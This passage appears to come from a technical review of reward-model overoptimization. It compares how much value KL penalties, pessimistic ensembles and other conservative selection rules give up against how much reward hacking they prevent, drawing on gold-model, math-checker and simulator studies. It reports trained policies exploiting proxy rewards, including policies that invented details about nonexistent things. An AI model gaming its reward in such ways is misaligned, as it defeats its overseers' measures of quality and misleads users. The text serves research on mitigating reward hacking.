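| Distance as a fraction of the best | Share of peak gain kept, best-of-N | Share of peak gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
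| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning is the more forgiving of the two methods on these curves, but its figures for short distances are doubtful. Gao and colleagues warn that its formula probably fails near zero, where it implies an infinite slope.

Equal errors in distance correspond to very different errors in the number of draws. If the best N is 1,000, half the best distance takes only about 11 draws, and one and a half times the best distance takes about 1.6 million. A developer who cut N from 1,000 to 11 would lose a quarter of the gain, and hardly anyone has the compute to make the opposite mistake. Excessive caution can lose at most the whole gain, because it ends at the reference policy. Past twice the best distance, however, best-of-N does worse than the reference policy, and the formula sets no limit on the decline.

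Gao and colleagues also tried several weights for the KL penalty and found that none changed the relation between distance and gold score. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, with the same gold score as an unpenalized run at that distance. In that setting, a researcher can read the value given up from the unpenalized curve alone. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, a penalty that holds the policy at half the best distance gives up about 15 per cent of the maximum gain in gold score. At any given distance, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but not higher gold scores, so a developer who judged the penalty by the proxy would have overrated it.

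### Noise alone is no reason for caution

Part of the gap between proxy and gold score is harmless. Suppose that the proxy score is the true value X plus noise Z that has nothing to do with the response's quality. Among responses with proxy score s, Gao and colleagues show, the average true value is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The formula is exact when X and Z are both normally distributed. If their variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average has an expected true value only 1 point above average. The proxy score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value. Under these conditions, harder selection never lowers the expected true value, so stopping early can only lose value.

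In the experiments the gold score did eventually fall, so some other kind of error must have caused this. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained only on cases in which longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after the extra length has stopped helping. They associate noise with the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves, and unfamiliar responses with β.

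A wide gap between proxy and gold score is therefore weak evidence for a penalty. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies from three model families, checked them with two gold models, and found that 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward had no counterpart in quality. Harmless noise with roughly 0.7 to 1.9 times the variance of true value would produce a gap of the same size. Stronger evidence came from the gold score levelling off while the proxy reward kept rising, which noise alone would not cause. Stopping optimization on this plateau would have given up almost nothing in gold score, while stopping during the earlier rise would have given up part of the gain. The plateau was still harmful in another way, because policies trained on one of the two proxies learned to invent details about nonexistent things in at least 97 per cent of test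 questions.

### What "no performance cost" can mean

Coste and colleagues used Gao's design to test pessimism. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five proxy reward models, using best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples and reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps. The conservative rules scored each response by the ensemble's minimum or by its mean minus a variance penalty.

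The amount of label noise largely determined whether there was any overoptimization for caution to prevent. The researchers had difficulty producing overoptimization with best-of-N when the labels were clean, even at 12,500 draws, and they used 25 per cent noise partly to make it appear. Caution would therefore look useless in a study run only with clean labels and essential in one with very noisy labels. A study should match its noise rate to that of the human data it simulates, or report results at several rates.

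In best-of-N runs, the ensemble raised the average gold score above a single reward model's by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. These gains are a misleading guide to how much noise changed the outcome, because the variance-penalty rule beat the single models about as often in both cases, on 57.2 per cent of prompts with clean labels and 58.2 per cent with noisy ones. The larger average gain with noisy labels must come from the size of the wins and losses, or from a lower baseline score.

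These win rates also help to separate caution from averaging, because the researchers measured the plain ensemble mean in the same way. With noisy labels, the percentages of prompts on which each rule beat a single reward model were:

| Method and proxy size | Plain mean | Variance penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 3.6 |
| Best-of-N, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 | 0.4 |
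| Best-of-N, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 | 6.9 |

Under best-of-N, averaging five models produced most of the improvement, and the penalty added little. Under reinforcement learning, the penalty produced more than half of the improvement. Value forgone relative to the mean is negative in every row, so caution helped on this measure. This evidence is indirect because each rule was compared with the single models, not with the other rule. The variation between single models was also often as large as the differences under best-of-N.

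The clearest loss in the study came from the KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty eliminated overoptimization only at a weight of 0.2, and the final gold score dropped markedly. With either conservative ensemble rule, a weight of 0.01 was enough, and the score did not noticeably fall. A developer who relied on the KL penalty alone would therefore give up value that a better rule could have kept, provided that training four more reward models counts as using the same information. All five models used the same preference data, so the ensemble required only more computation.

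Coste and colleagues conclude from results like these that an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevents overoptimization "at no performance cost". The claim is sound if it means that adding the small penalty did not lower the ensemble's final score, and that the conservative rules matched or beat a single model at every KL weight tried. It does not establish how much higher a gold score the candidates could have yielded. The researchers also observe that performance seems to "stay close to optimal" in a longer run of 10,000 steps, but they report no oracle, so "optimal" can only refer to the highest score that the tested methods reached.

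For best-of-N, an oracle would have required no extra scoring, because the gold model had already scored all 12,500 responses to each prompt. A result from Yu and colleagues suggests how high the oracle's score might have been. If true values are normally distributed, the best of N draws is on average M_N standard deviations above the mean, where M_N is slightly below √(2 log N). No selection rule can achieve a higher average. For 12,500 draws, M_N is about 3.9.

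If the proxy's noise has the same variance as the true values, M_N and the noise formula together imply that choosing the highest proxy score gains 3.9/√2, or about 2.8 standard deviations. The remaining 1.1 of the oracle's 3.9 is an information gap, since no rule using only those scores can rank the responses better. A conservative rule that gained 2.0 would fall 1.9 short of the oracle, and 0.8 of that shortfall would be avoidable. Compared only with a single model whose gain had fallen to 1.5 through overoptimization, the same rule would appear to have given up nothing.

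The comparison also depends on which single model is the baseline. Coste and colleagues use the average result of all five. In best-of-N with clean labels, optimizing against the model with the worst validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against some models with better losses did. A developer could not have picked the safe model by validation loss, so the average is a fair baseline for someone with no other information. A developer with a gold standard or some human checks could have chosen better.

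### How much optimization the data can support

Whether a limit on optimization is too tight depends partly on how much the proxy could have learned. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling on the average gain over the reference policy:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of true value among responses, K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. The remaining quantity, p, is the share of all possible responses that would be suitable answers to a given prompt. It stands in for how much the comparisons made on some prompts help with others.

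The first part of the ceiling, σ√(2K), comes from the distance limit. A policy that stays within K of the reference can't put enough probability on the best responses to gain more than this, even if the best responses are known. The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. In the theory, true values are independent, so the data contain no information about responses outside the comparisons, and the best possible policy picks the highest-valued of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

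Suppose that p is 0.01. With 600 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is about 2.6, and the data support a gain of at most 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7 and the data support at most 4.2σ, so 500 times as much data does not quite double the maximum. If a developer capped KL divergence at 2 nats, the policy could gain at most 2σ, which is well below what the larger dataset supports but only slightly below what the smaller one does. With the smaller dataset, raising the cap to 8 nats would increase the maximum gain only from 2σ to 2.3σ, and the policy would have much more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

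Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, but a developer can make the same diagnosis in a simulation by varying K and M separately. If loosening the limit on the policy raises the gold score and giving the proxy more data hardly changes it, the limit is too tight. If more data raises the gold score and loosening the limit does not, the limit is already as loose as the data can support, and a developer who tightened it to that point would give up little.

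To test the theory, the researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The gold model then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any N. With clean labels and the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this score between training-set sizes, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. Across all proxy sizes and both kinds of label, the curve explained between 94.7 and 99.2 per cent. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-N with an idealized KL-penalized policy, which weights each stored response by the exponential of its proxy score.

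The fit is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent in the first case and, with noisy labels and the smallest proxy, fit slightly better than the square root. Because a and b were free, the test is also weak evidence for the constants in the ceiling. In the four prompts examined, the true values were not quite normal and had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, which would tend to put the best response closer to the average than the theory assumes.

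The experiment provides a comparator for measuring forgone value, but it doesn't test a conservative policy. The comparator is the gain from an unpenalized optimizer that stops at the best N, which the gold model picks on the test prompts themselves. The accompanying theory is also limited in how it treats excellent but unfamiliar responses. In the theory, a response absent from the comparisons has exactly average expected value, so any loss from ignoring it counts as an information gap. Real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones and can sometimes recognize a good response that doesn't closely resemble anything in the comparisons, so they may be able to avoid part of this loss.

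### Penalties that were too strong

Few gold-model studies aim to measure the loss from caution, but several report results at different penalty strengths. The largest loss appears in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). The experiment used online direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the preferred response in each of a stream of newly labelled pairs. A coefficient β sets how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to the reference. The researchers tried five values of β and rated the resulting policies with a gold model on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into an expected win rate.

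The gold rating peaked at 357 with β = 0.1 and at 1,122 with β = 0.002. If these ratings follow the usual chess formula, a gap of 765 points means the less constrained policy would win about 99 per cent of comparisons. The policy barely moved under the stronger penalty, with a KL divergence of 0.061, compared with 0.887 under the weaker one. Each rating is the peak of its run, so training either policy for too long doesn't affect the comparison. The weakest penalty tested gave the highest rating, so an even weaker one might have done better, and the true loss at β = 0.1 may be larger. However, the ratings did not rise each time the penalty was weakened, and the researchers caution that the results don't identify a safe amount of divergence.

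Uncertainty penalties can also be too strong. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, a penalty weight of zero performed about as well as a standard reward model, a weight of 10 gave the best results, and a weight of 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty was much less sensitive to its weight, with similar results across most of the values they tried. The two studies measured uncertainty differently, so their weights are not comparable.

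A KL weight that works for one model may be far too strong for another. The four policies in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used weights from 0.005 to 0.1, a twentyfold range. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) likewise found that the useful amount of KL divergence varied with model size. A study that uses one standard weight for every model may therefore be measuring the effects of poor tuning in some of them. Tuning the weight separately for each model removes that problem.

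Even a well-tuned constant KL weight can leave an avoidable loss. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed KL penalty with one whose weight fell to a half, a third and so on in successive rounds of training, and the falling weight did notably better. Resetting the reference to the current policy at each round did better still, although in theory both schemes lead to the same policy if every round runs to completion. The researchers think the resets work because they hold the policy near the good responses it has already found, while a falling weight only loosens its tie to the original policy. Both schemes used the same reward model as the fixed penalty, so the improvement required no new information about quality.

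Fresh labels can also relax the limits. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times during optimization should raise the final gold score by βd log k, where β comes from the reinforcement-learning curve. In simulations of repeated retraining, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, though the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, but it limited how far optimization could go.

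Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large reasoning projects that trained successfully without one, and calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without fixing the proxy. One of the two projects used rule-based rewards, which leave less room for error than a learned score, so its success is weak evidence of how much the penalty helps or hurts when the reward is a learned model of preferences.

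Conservative training may also do harm that appears only in a later stage. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a reasoning model trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited its reward more when it later trained on its own new responses. The paper approximates this later damage as aβ^b + c, where β is the strength of the earlier penalty and all three constants are positive. It then picks the β that minimizes the damage minus λ times the quality reached in the first stage. The result depends on λ, the weight the researcher gives to that quality relative to the damage. If the effect is general, a gold-model comparison made at the end of the first stage understates the harm done by a strong penalty.

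### Pessimistic ensembles without a reward model

Ensembles can be too cautious even without a reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits the preference data into L parts and trains one policy on each with a version of DPO. After adjusting the policies to a common scale, it combines them by giving each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns it. Suppose two policies give response A probabilities of 0.10 and 0.10, and response B 0.30 and 0.05. B has the higher average, but the combined policy makes it half as likely as A.

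The researchers measured win rates against the initial model with AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark judged by a language model, so their gold standard is the judge's preferences rather than a fixed reward model's score. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then declined sharply. The ensemble, which had two members for the Zephyr and Mistral models and three for Llama, improved and then levelled off. At each method's best point, the ensemble won 76.1 per cent of comparisons on Llama and 87.2 per cent on Mistral, while an earlier pessimistic method, χ²PO, won 70.7 and 82.8 per cent. The ensemble learned from the same preferences as χ²PO, so by this judge χ²PO's avoidable loss was at least 5.4 percentage points on Llama and 4.4 on Mistral.

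Adding members beyond two lowered the win rate on Zephyr and Mistral. Barla and colleagues attribute this to each member having less data to learn from, and under their theory the best choice is the smallest ensemble that is still reliably pessimistic. But adding members also makes the minimum more pessimistic, since each new member can lower a response's score. The experiment changes both the data per member and the degree of pessimism, so the drop in win rate doesn't show how much value is lost to pessimism alone. Comparing the minimum with the average of the same members' probabilities would isolate the effect of the minimum, because the data per member would stay fixed.

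## Measuring the loss where the right answer can be checked

People can always dispute whether a large reward model's scores reflect true value. Correctness on a school mathematics problem is less disputable, because a program can compare the final number with the known answer. Programs can also check multiple-choice answers and run tests on code. This checking takes little compute, so a researcher can mark every candidate in a pool, including those the cautious rule rejected.

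### From marked answers to a loss

The researcher draws K responses to each question from the reference policy, stores the score and the penalty for each, and runs the checker on all of them. Sorting the pool by the plain score and then by the penalized score gives the accuracy of both rules at every N up to K, by the formula for stored pools given earlier. The oracle needs no sorting, because it succeeds whenever at least one of the N responses is right. If c of the K stored responses are right, its chance of success on that question is

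1 − (K − c choose N) / (K choose N)

where the fraction is the probability that N random picks miss every right answer. With 3 right answers among 512 and N = 64, the oracle succeeds 33 per cent of the time.

The researcher should apply the formula to each question before averaging. Suppose each draw has a 0.1 chance of being right on half of the questions and no chance on the rest. Average accuracy is then 5 per cent. Applying the formula to that average gives an oracle accuracy of 96 per cent at N = 64, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

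Guessing also inflates the oracle's score. A model that picks at random among five options will draw the right letter at least once in 32 tries 99.9 per cent of the time, and no selection rule could identify those lucky draws by their quality. Much of the gap to the oracle on multiple-choice questions therefore exists because the oracle uses the correct answer, which a selection rule does not have.

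The researcher counts the questions on which caution turned a wrong answer into a right one and those on which it did the reverse. The difference in accuracy is only the net of these two counts. The counts also give the standard error of that difference, which is about √(d/n) if exactly one of the two rules is right on a share d of n questions. With d at 10 per cent, 500 questions give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. It takes about 1,000 questions for a two-point loss to reach twice its standard error, and about 4,000 for a one-point loss.

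Repeating the comparison at several penalty weights shows where a larger penalty starts to lower accuracy. As the weight increases, accuracy should rise while the penalty mostly removes exploits and fall once it mostly removes right answers. The turning point depends on the number of candidates, N, because four candidates contain fewer exploits than 512. Each curve should therefore use a single value of N.

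### A penalty on what a small network predicts badly

Yu and colleagues ran most of this procedure. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote the responses, and a reward model trained on OpenAssistant conversations scored them. The penalty was the prediction error of a second network, trained to reproduce the features in the reward model's first ten layers. This second network was trained on the language model's responses to GSM8K training questions, without correctness labels.

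On GSM8K, the cautious rule's final accuracy was 81.1 per cent, 9.6 points above the unpenalized rule's at the same N and 1.8 points above the unpenalized rule's best. The paper's headline gains of 15.5 and 4.2 per cent are relative, and they are calculated from the cautious rule's peak of 82.6 per cent instead of its final accuracy. The paper also describes accuracy under the penalty as rising steadily with N, but its reported accuracy falls 1.5 points from that peak.

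A separate sweep varied the weight of the penalty. The researchers first put the reward and the penalty on a common scale, so a weight of 0 means the reward model alone and a weight of 1 means the penalty alone. They repeated the sweep with an older kind of penalty, random network distillation, in which the second network learns to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's. The percentages of right answers on GSM8K were:

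| Weight | Reward-model features, N = 512 | Random features, N = 512 | Reward-model features, best N | Random features, best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 78.7 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 78.4 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 |

With reward-model features, more caution helped up to a weight of 0.8. Beyond that, final accuracy fell from 81.0 to 79.8 per cent, and accuracy at the best N fell from 82.1 to 81.3 per cent. These small declines are weak evidence of excessive caution. Even with all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 0.9 points if the two rules differed on one question in ten. The main experiment measured the same two rules again and found gaps of 0.8 points at N = 512 and 1.3 points at the best N.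 The weights tested are also widely spaced at this end. If the mix is linear, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward at 0.8, and the next step removes the reward altogether. Testing weights of 0.9 and 0.95 would show more precisely where accuracy starts to fall.

The random features give a clearer example of a loss. As their weight rose from 0 to 0.8, accuracy at N = 512 improved by 3.7 points, but accuracy at the best N fell at every step. At a weight of 1, accuracy at the best N was 1.9 points below the unpenalized rule's best. A study that tested only N = 512 would have reported this penalty as a success, even though drawing fewer candidates would have worked better.

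A developer can't choose such a penalty by how well its network trains. Yu and colleagues found that larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but worked less well as penalties, a difference that was visible only when answers were checked. The larger predictors probably did worse because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. The paper's appendix gives two values for the weight in the main experiment, 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the list of settings. The second seems more likely, since a weight of 0.2 ended at 72.5 per cent in the sweep.

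Yu and colleagues do not report a measured oracle accuracy. An oracle's accuracy cannot fall as N grows, so at N = 512 it must be at least as high as the 82.7 per cent that one version of their penalty reached on GSM8K. They could have found the exact figure just by running the checker on the rejected responses.

The oracle does appear in their theory, where they prove that the cautious rule's shortfall, as a share of the oracle's value, shrinks toward zero as N grows. The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right about one set of features and that true value depends only on those features. Anything unfamiliar about a response therefore adds nothing to its value, so the theorem doesn't cover responses that are good in unfamiliar ways.

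### Where the reward model was the weak part

The penalty network had seen only GSM8K questions when Yu and colleagues applied it to MATH-500 and BBH-Hard (their label for the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark). On both, the penalty alone did best:

| Rule | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BBH-Hard, best N | BBH-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
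| Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty alone scored 2.1 points higher on MATH-500 and 5.6 points higher on BBH-Hard than the reward model at its best N, so the value forgone by using it was negative. The combined rule lost accuracy because it gave the reward too much weight, which means the avoidable loss here came from too little caution. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's superficial preferences dominate its scores when the questions are much harder than those it was trained on.

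The right amount of caution therefore depends on how accurate the reward model is on the questions at hand. On GSM8K its score still helped, and removing it seems to have made results slightly worse. A penalty weight tuned on GSM8K would have been too low for the other two sets, and a developer could have learned this only by checking some answers from each.

Surprisingly, a network trained on school mathematics picks out right answers to reasoning problems from other fields. Familiar content is unlikely to explain this, and the completeness or layout of the responses may explain it better. On the two harder sets, the researchers cut responses off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and a response cut off before it gives an answer counts as wrong, however good its reasoning. They also observe that the reward model tends to overrate long responses, which could make it pick more of the ones that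 were cut off.

### Is caution about the whole distribution too conservative?

The method of Huang and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues consider too conservative, limits the χ² divergence between the selected responses and the reference policy. This divergence is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the new policy's responses, minus one, and it controls how much harm the reward model's errors can do. If their mean square is ε² on the reference policy's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds their average size on the new policy's responses by

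ε · √(1 + χ²)

For best-of-N, 1 + χ² is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so the bound grows with the square root of N. Huang and colleagues prove that the harm can grow this fast by showing that, for any N, there are problems on which best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least 0.95 · ε · √(N/32). With ε at 0.01, this minimum shortfall is about 0.01 at N = 32 and 0.04 at N = 512. Their own method avoids this growth.

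A small example shows how much accuracy conservative optimization can give up. Suppose that a model is equally likely to give four responses, which score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that a conservative rule maximizes the average score minus half the χ² divergence from the model's original distribution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, here 2/3. The four probabilities are 0, 8, 33 and 58 per cent. If the top scorer is the only right answer, the conservative rule succeeds 58 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing the top scorer succeeds every time. If the top scorer is an exploit and only the second is right, the conservative rule succeeds 33 per cent of the time and always choosing the top scorer never does. Across a mix of these two cases, the conservative rule is right more often only if the top scorer is an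 exploit on more than 56 per cent of questions.

The probabilities are the same in both cases because the rule uses only the scores and the reference policy. This is essentially Yu and colleagues' objection. A penalty calculated for each response could in principle lower the exploit's score without changing the excellent answer's score.

Their evidence that the objection matters in practice is weak. Huang and colleagues' method struggled to beat best-of-N at its best N, but that N is chosen using the correct answers, so failing to beat it doesn't show that the method is too cautious. Yu and colleagues also plot a χ² rule against their own on GSM8K, but they don't give its accuracy figures or list the strength they used. If they set the limit too tight, the curve reflects poor tuning.

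The claim is plausible, because protecting against the worst case must give up some true value when the reward model's errors are milder. Measuring that loss would require varying the χ² limit on a pool of answers marked right or wrong and, at each setting, adding up the probability that moves from right answers to wrong ones.

### How many checked answers a developer needs

Tuning any of these rules takes some answered questions. Khalaf and colleagues show how a marked pool can locate the best N. They start from the density of the winner's rank u under the proxy score, N·u^(N−1). Differentiating it with respect to N shows that accuracy rises with N as long as the average of

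r(u) · (1/N + log u)

over best-of-N winners is positive, where r(u) is the share of right answers at rank u. The factor in brackets changes sign at u = e^(−1/N), which is 0.94 for N = 16. A larger N then helps if the right answers among the winners lie mostly in the top 6 per cent of scores, and hurts if they lie mostly below it, with each answer weighted by the size of the factor.

The curve of true value against N can turn more than once, which makes the search for the best N harder. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, but the theorem as stated is too strong. Suppose that half the responses are right between the 30th and 90th percentiles of the score, half are right in the top 0.1 per cent, and none are right anywhere else. Best-of-N is then right 30 per cent of the time at N = 1, 36 per cent at N = 2, 3 per cent at N = 50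 and 43 per cent at N = 2,000. A developer who stopped at the first decline would choose N = 2 and give up 7 percentage points compared with N = 2,000.

Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers this case. The accuracy curve can't change direction more times than the relation between score rank and correctness does, so a single peak is guaranteed only if that relation has a single peak. Excellent responses that score higher than a band of exploits would break this condition.

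Their results also show that a pool's size limits what it can reveal. If two reward models differ only in their top share δ of responses, their accuracies at N differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. A flaw, or a cluster of excellent answers, in the top 0.1 per cent can therefore change accuracy at N = 32 by at most about 3 points. A developer who plans to draw 1,000 candidates needs pools of at least 1,000 responses for some questions, because adding questions with 32 responses each would reveal almost nothing about the highest scores.

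How quickly trouble appears depends on the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues analyze the case where errors are independent of true value and true value has an upper limit. With normally distributed errors, an extreme score remains good evidence of quality, and selection keeps improving as N grows. With somewhat heavier tails (the Laplace distribution), the improvement levels off. With very heavy tails, extreme scores come mostly from error, and accuracy eventually returns to that of a random draw. In the first two cases, a cap on N never increases true value and may reduce it.

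Reward scores alone did not distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones. In tests on real reward models, Gui and colleagues compared three predictors of where a cap on N would help, measuring each by the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The spread of the top scores, which needs no marked answers, reached only 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Correctness among the top eighth of scores reached 0.98 and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97, but with only nine harmful cases among the 130, the difference is too small to show which predictor is better. Ranking accuracy may be the better first screen when marked answers are scarce, because it uses all 32 marked responses to a question, while the other measure uses only the top four.

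A few hundred questions can be enough to set a small number of weights. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, pooled the scores of four small language models, each of which rated a response by the average log-probability it gave to the response's tokens. The researchers fitted one weight per model on 200 GSM8K questions, choosing the weights that gave the highest expected share of right answers, and tested the result on the other 1,119. One model wrote up to 200 responses to each question. The percentages of right answers, averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200, were:

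| Model that wrote the responses | Single draw | Best uncalibrated best-of-N | Equal weights | Fitted weights, sampled | Fitted weights, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

The last two columns directly measure a loss from caution. Both use the same responses and weights, but one always takes the highest-scoring response, while the other samples at random, with higher-scoring responses more probable. Sampling stays closer to the model's ordinary behaviour, but it lost between 0.4 and 2.6 points. There was little need for this caution here because the fitted score was already a fairly good guide to correctness.

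When the highest-scoring response was chosen, equal weights scored 5 to 10 points lower than fitted weights for the first three models. Only a developer who has the 200 answered questions can avoid that loss. Marking 200 responses to each question produces 40,000 marks but requires only 200 answer keys. Two hundred questions would be too few for finer choices, because the standard error is 3.5 points when accuracy is near 50 per cent. They were also too few for one shortcut that Wang and colleagues tried, which calculated the weights from the estimated correlations between the models' scores. With Gemma's responses, that shortcut did no better than a single draw.

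They also found that a misleading proxy can be useful. They paired a vision-language model with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set, and tested the pair on multiple-choice questions about pictures. When the proxy was right less than about 40 per cent of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, the fitted weight turned negative, so the proxy's preference for an answer counted against that answer. Accuracy then rose above what the model achieved alone. Ordinary conservative optimization would have given up this gain, because it can at most ignore a misleading proxy.

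### Simulators with a known true reward

In a simulator, the designer can write down the true reward and hide it from the agent, so the agent's behavior can be graded on a scale instead of marked right or wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses several such simulators. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards vehicle speed, while the true reward is based on commuting time. The proxy in the pandemic task leaves out political costs, and the proxy in the glucose task uses the expected cost of treating the patient instead of a measure based on blood sugar. In a fourth task, an agent waters tomatoes on a grid.

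Their agent assumes that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and it prepares for the worst reward function that fits this assumption. With both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, a policy that raises the proxy by P is certain to improve true reward by at least

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action. A gain of P requires a χ² of at least P², and the formula charges only for movement beyond that minimum. Suppose that r is 0.7 and P is 1. A policy that moves no further than it must has a guaranteed gain of 0.7. If χ² is 2, the guarantee falls to about −0.01, and the policy might be no better than the reference. An earlier method, ORPO, charges for the whole distance.

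The robust policies had the highest worst-case returns. Liu and colleagues described the policies' true returns, which determine the value forgone, as "competitive with baselines". This leaves room for a modest loss, and the worst-case result can't rule one out because worst-case return is what the robust policy maximizes. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the researchers also drew 1,000 reward functions consistent with each assumed correlation. The robust policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This supports using it when nobody knows the true reward, but an average over possible rewards doesn't measure its return under the actual one.

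The choice of r also affects the comparison. Liu and colleagues picked the value with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require access to the true reward, whereas ORPO's published procedure picks the value with the best true return. Using the true return to choose r favours ORPO and would make the robust policy appear to give up more than it does. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy reward is √(1 − r²)/r, so it was about 3.2 for traffic and 0.5 for glucose. As with the GSM8K sweep, the useful plot is true return against r.

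The evaluation also excluded trajectories that entered situations the reference policy never visits, and it reported their frequency separately. These trajectories may include both the agent's worst exploits and its best discoveries.

### Right answers that the checker or the penalty misses

The GSM8K prompt includes an instruction to put the final number on a line that begins with four hash marks. The responses used to train Yu and colleagues' penalty network mostly follow this instruction, so the penalty tends to be lower for responses that do. The answer checker also appears to require this format. Yu and colleagues say that most responses to easy questions contain the right answer but don't always follow the format, and that the penalty at least filters out the badly formatted ones.

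In one example, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th place out of 1,000 to first. The example can't show whether the reasoning or the layout made the solution look familiar. Some of the 9.6-point gain may also come from better formatting rather than better arithmetic.

Two controls would separate these effects. The first is a lenient checker that accepts the right number wherever it appears in the response. The second is a filter that removes every response without the required line before any rule is applied. The filter uses only the instruction in the prompt, so it should be one of the comparators. If the unpenalized rule matched the cautious one after filtering, the penalty's advantage would have come from excluding badly formatted responses, which the filter does more simply.

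A binary check also can't show that one correct answer is better than another. If a pool contains 100 routine solutions and one short, original proof, all correct, a rule that always rejects the proof loses no accuracy. Rejecting unusual correct answers lowers accuracy only on questions where the pool contains no usual correct ones, and those questions are probably a small minority.

A marked pool can reveal more if the researcher compares how often each rule rejects correct answers of different degrees of unusualness. Best-of-N rejects every response but one, so a useful definition of rejection works in pairs. For each correct response and each wrong response to the same question, the researcher records whether the rule ranks the wrong one higher. Sorting the correct responses by how unusual they are, and averaging within each group, might give a table like this one, in which the figures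 are invented:

| Correct responses | Share of all correct responses | Ranked below a wrong one, plain score | Ranked below a wrong one, penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 30% | 15% |
| Unusual | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 19% |

Overall, the penalty cuts the error rate from 30 to 19 per cent, but it nearly doubles the rate for unusual answers. Unusualness has to be measured independently of the penalty, because sorting answers by the penalty's own estimate would produce this pattern almost automatically. For mathematics, the researcher could group solutions by method and count how often each method occurs. Putting every final answer into the same format before calculating the penalty would keep differences in layout from counting as originality.

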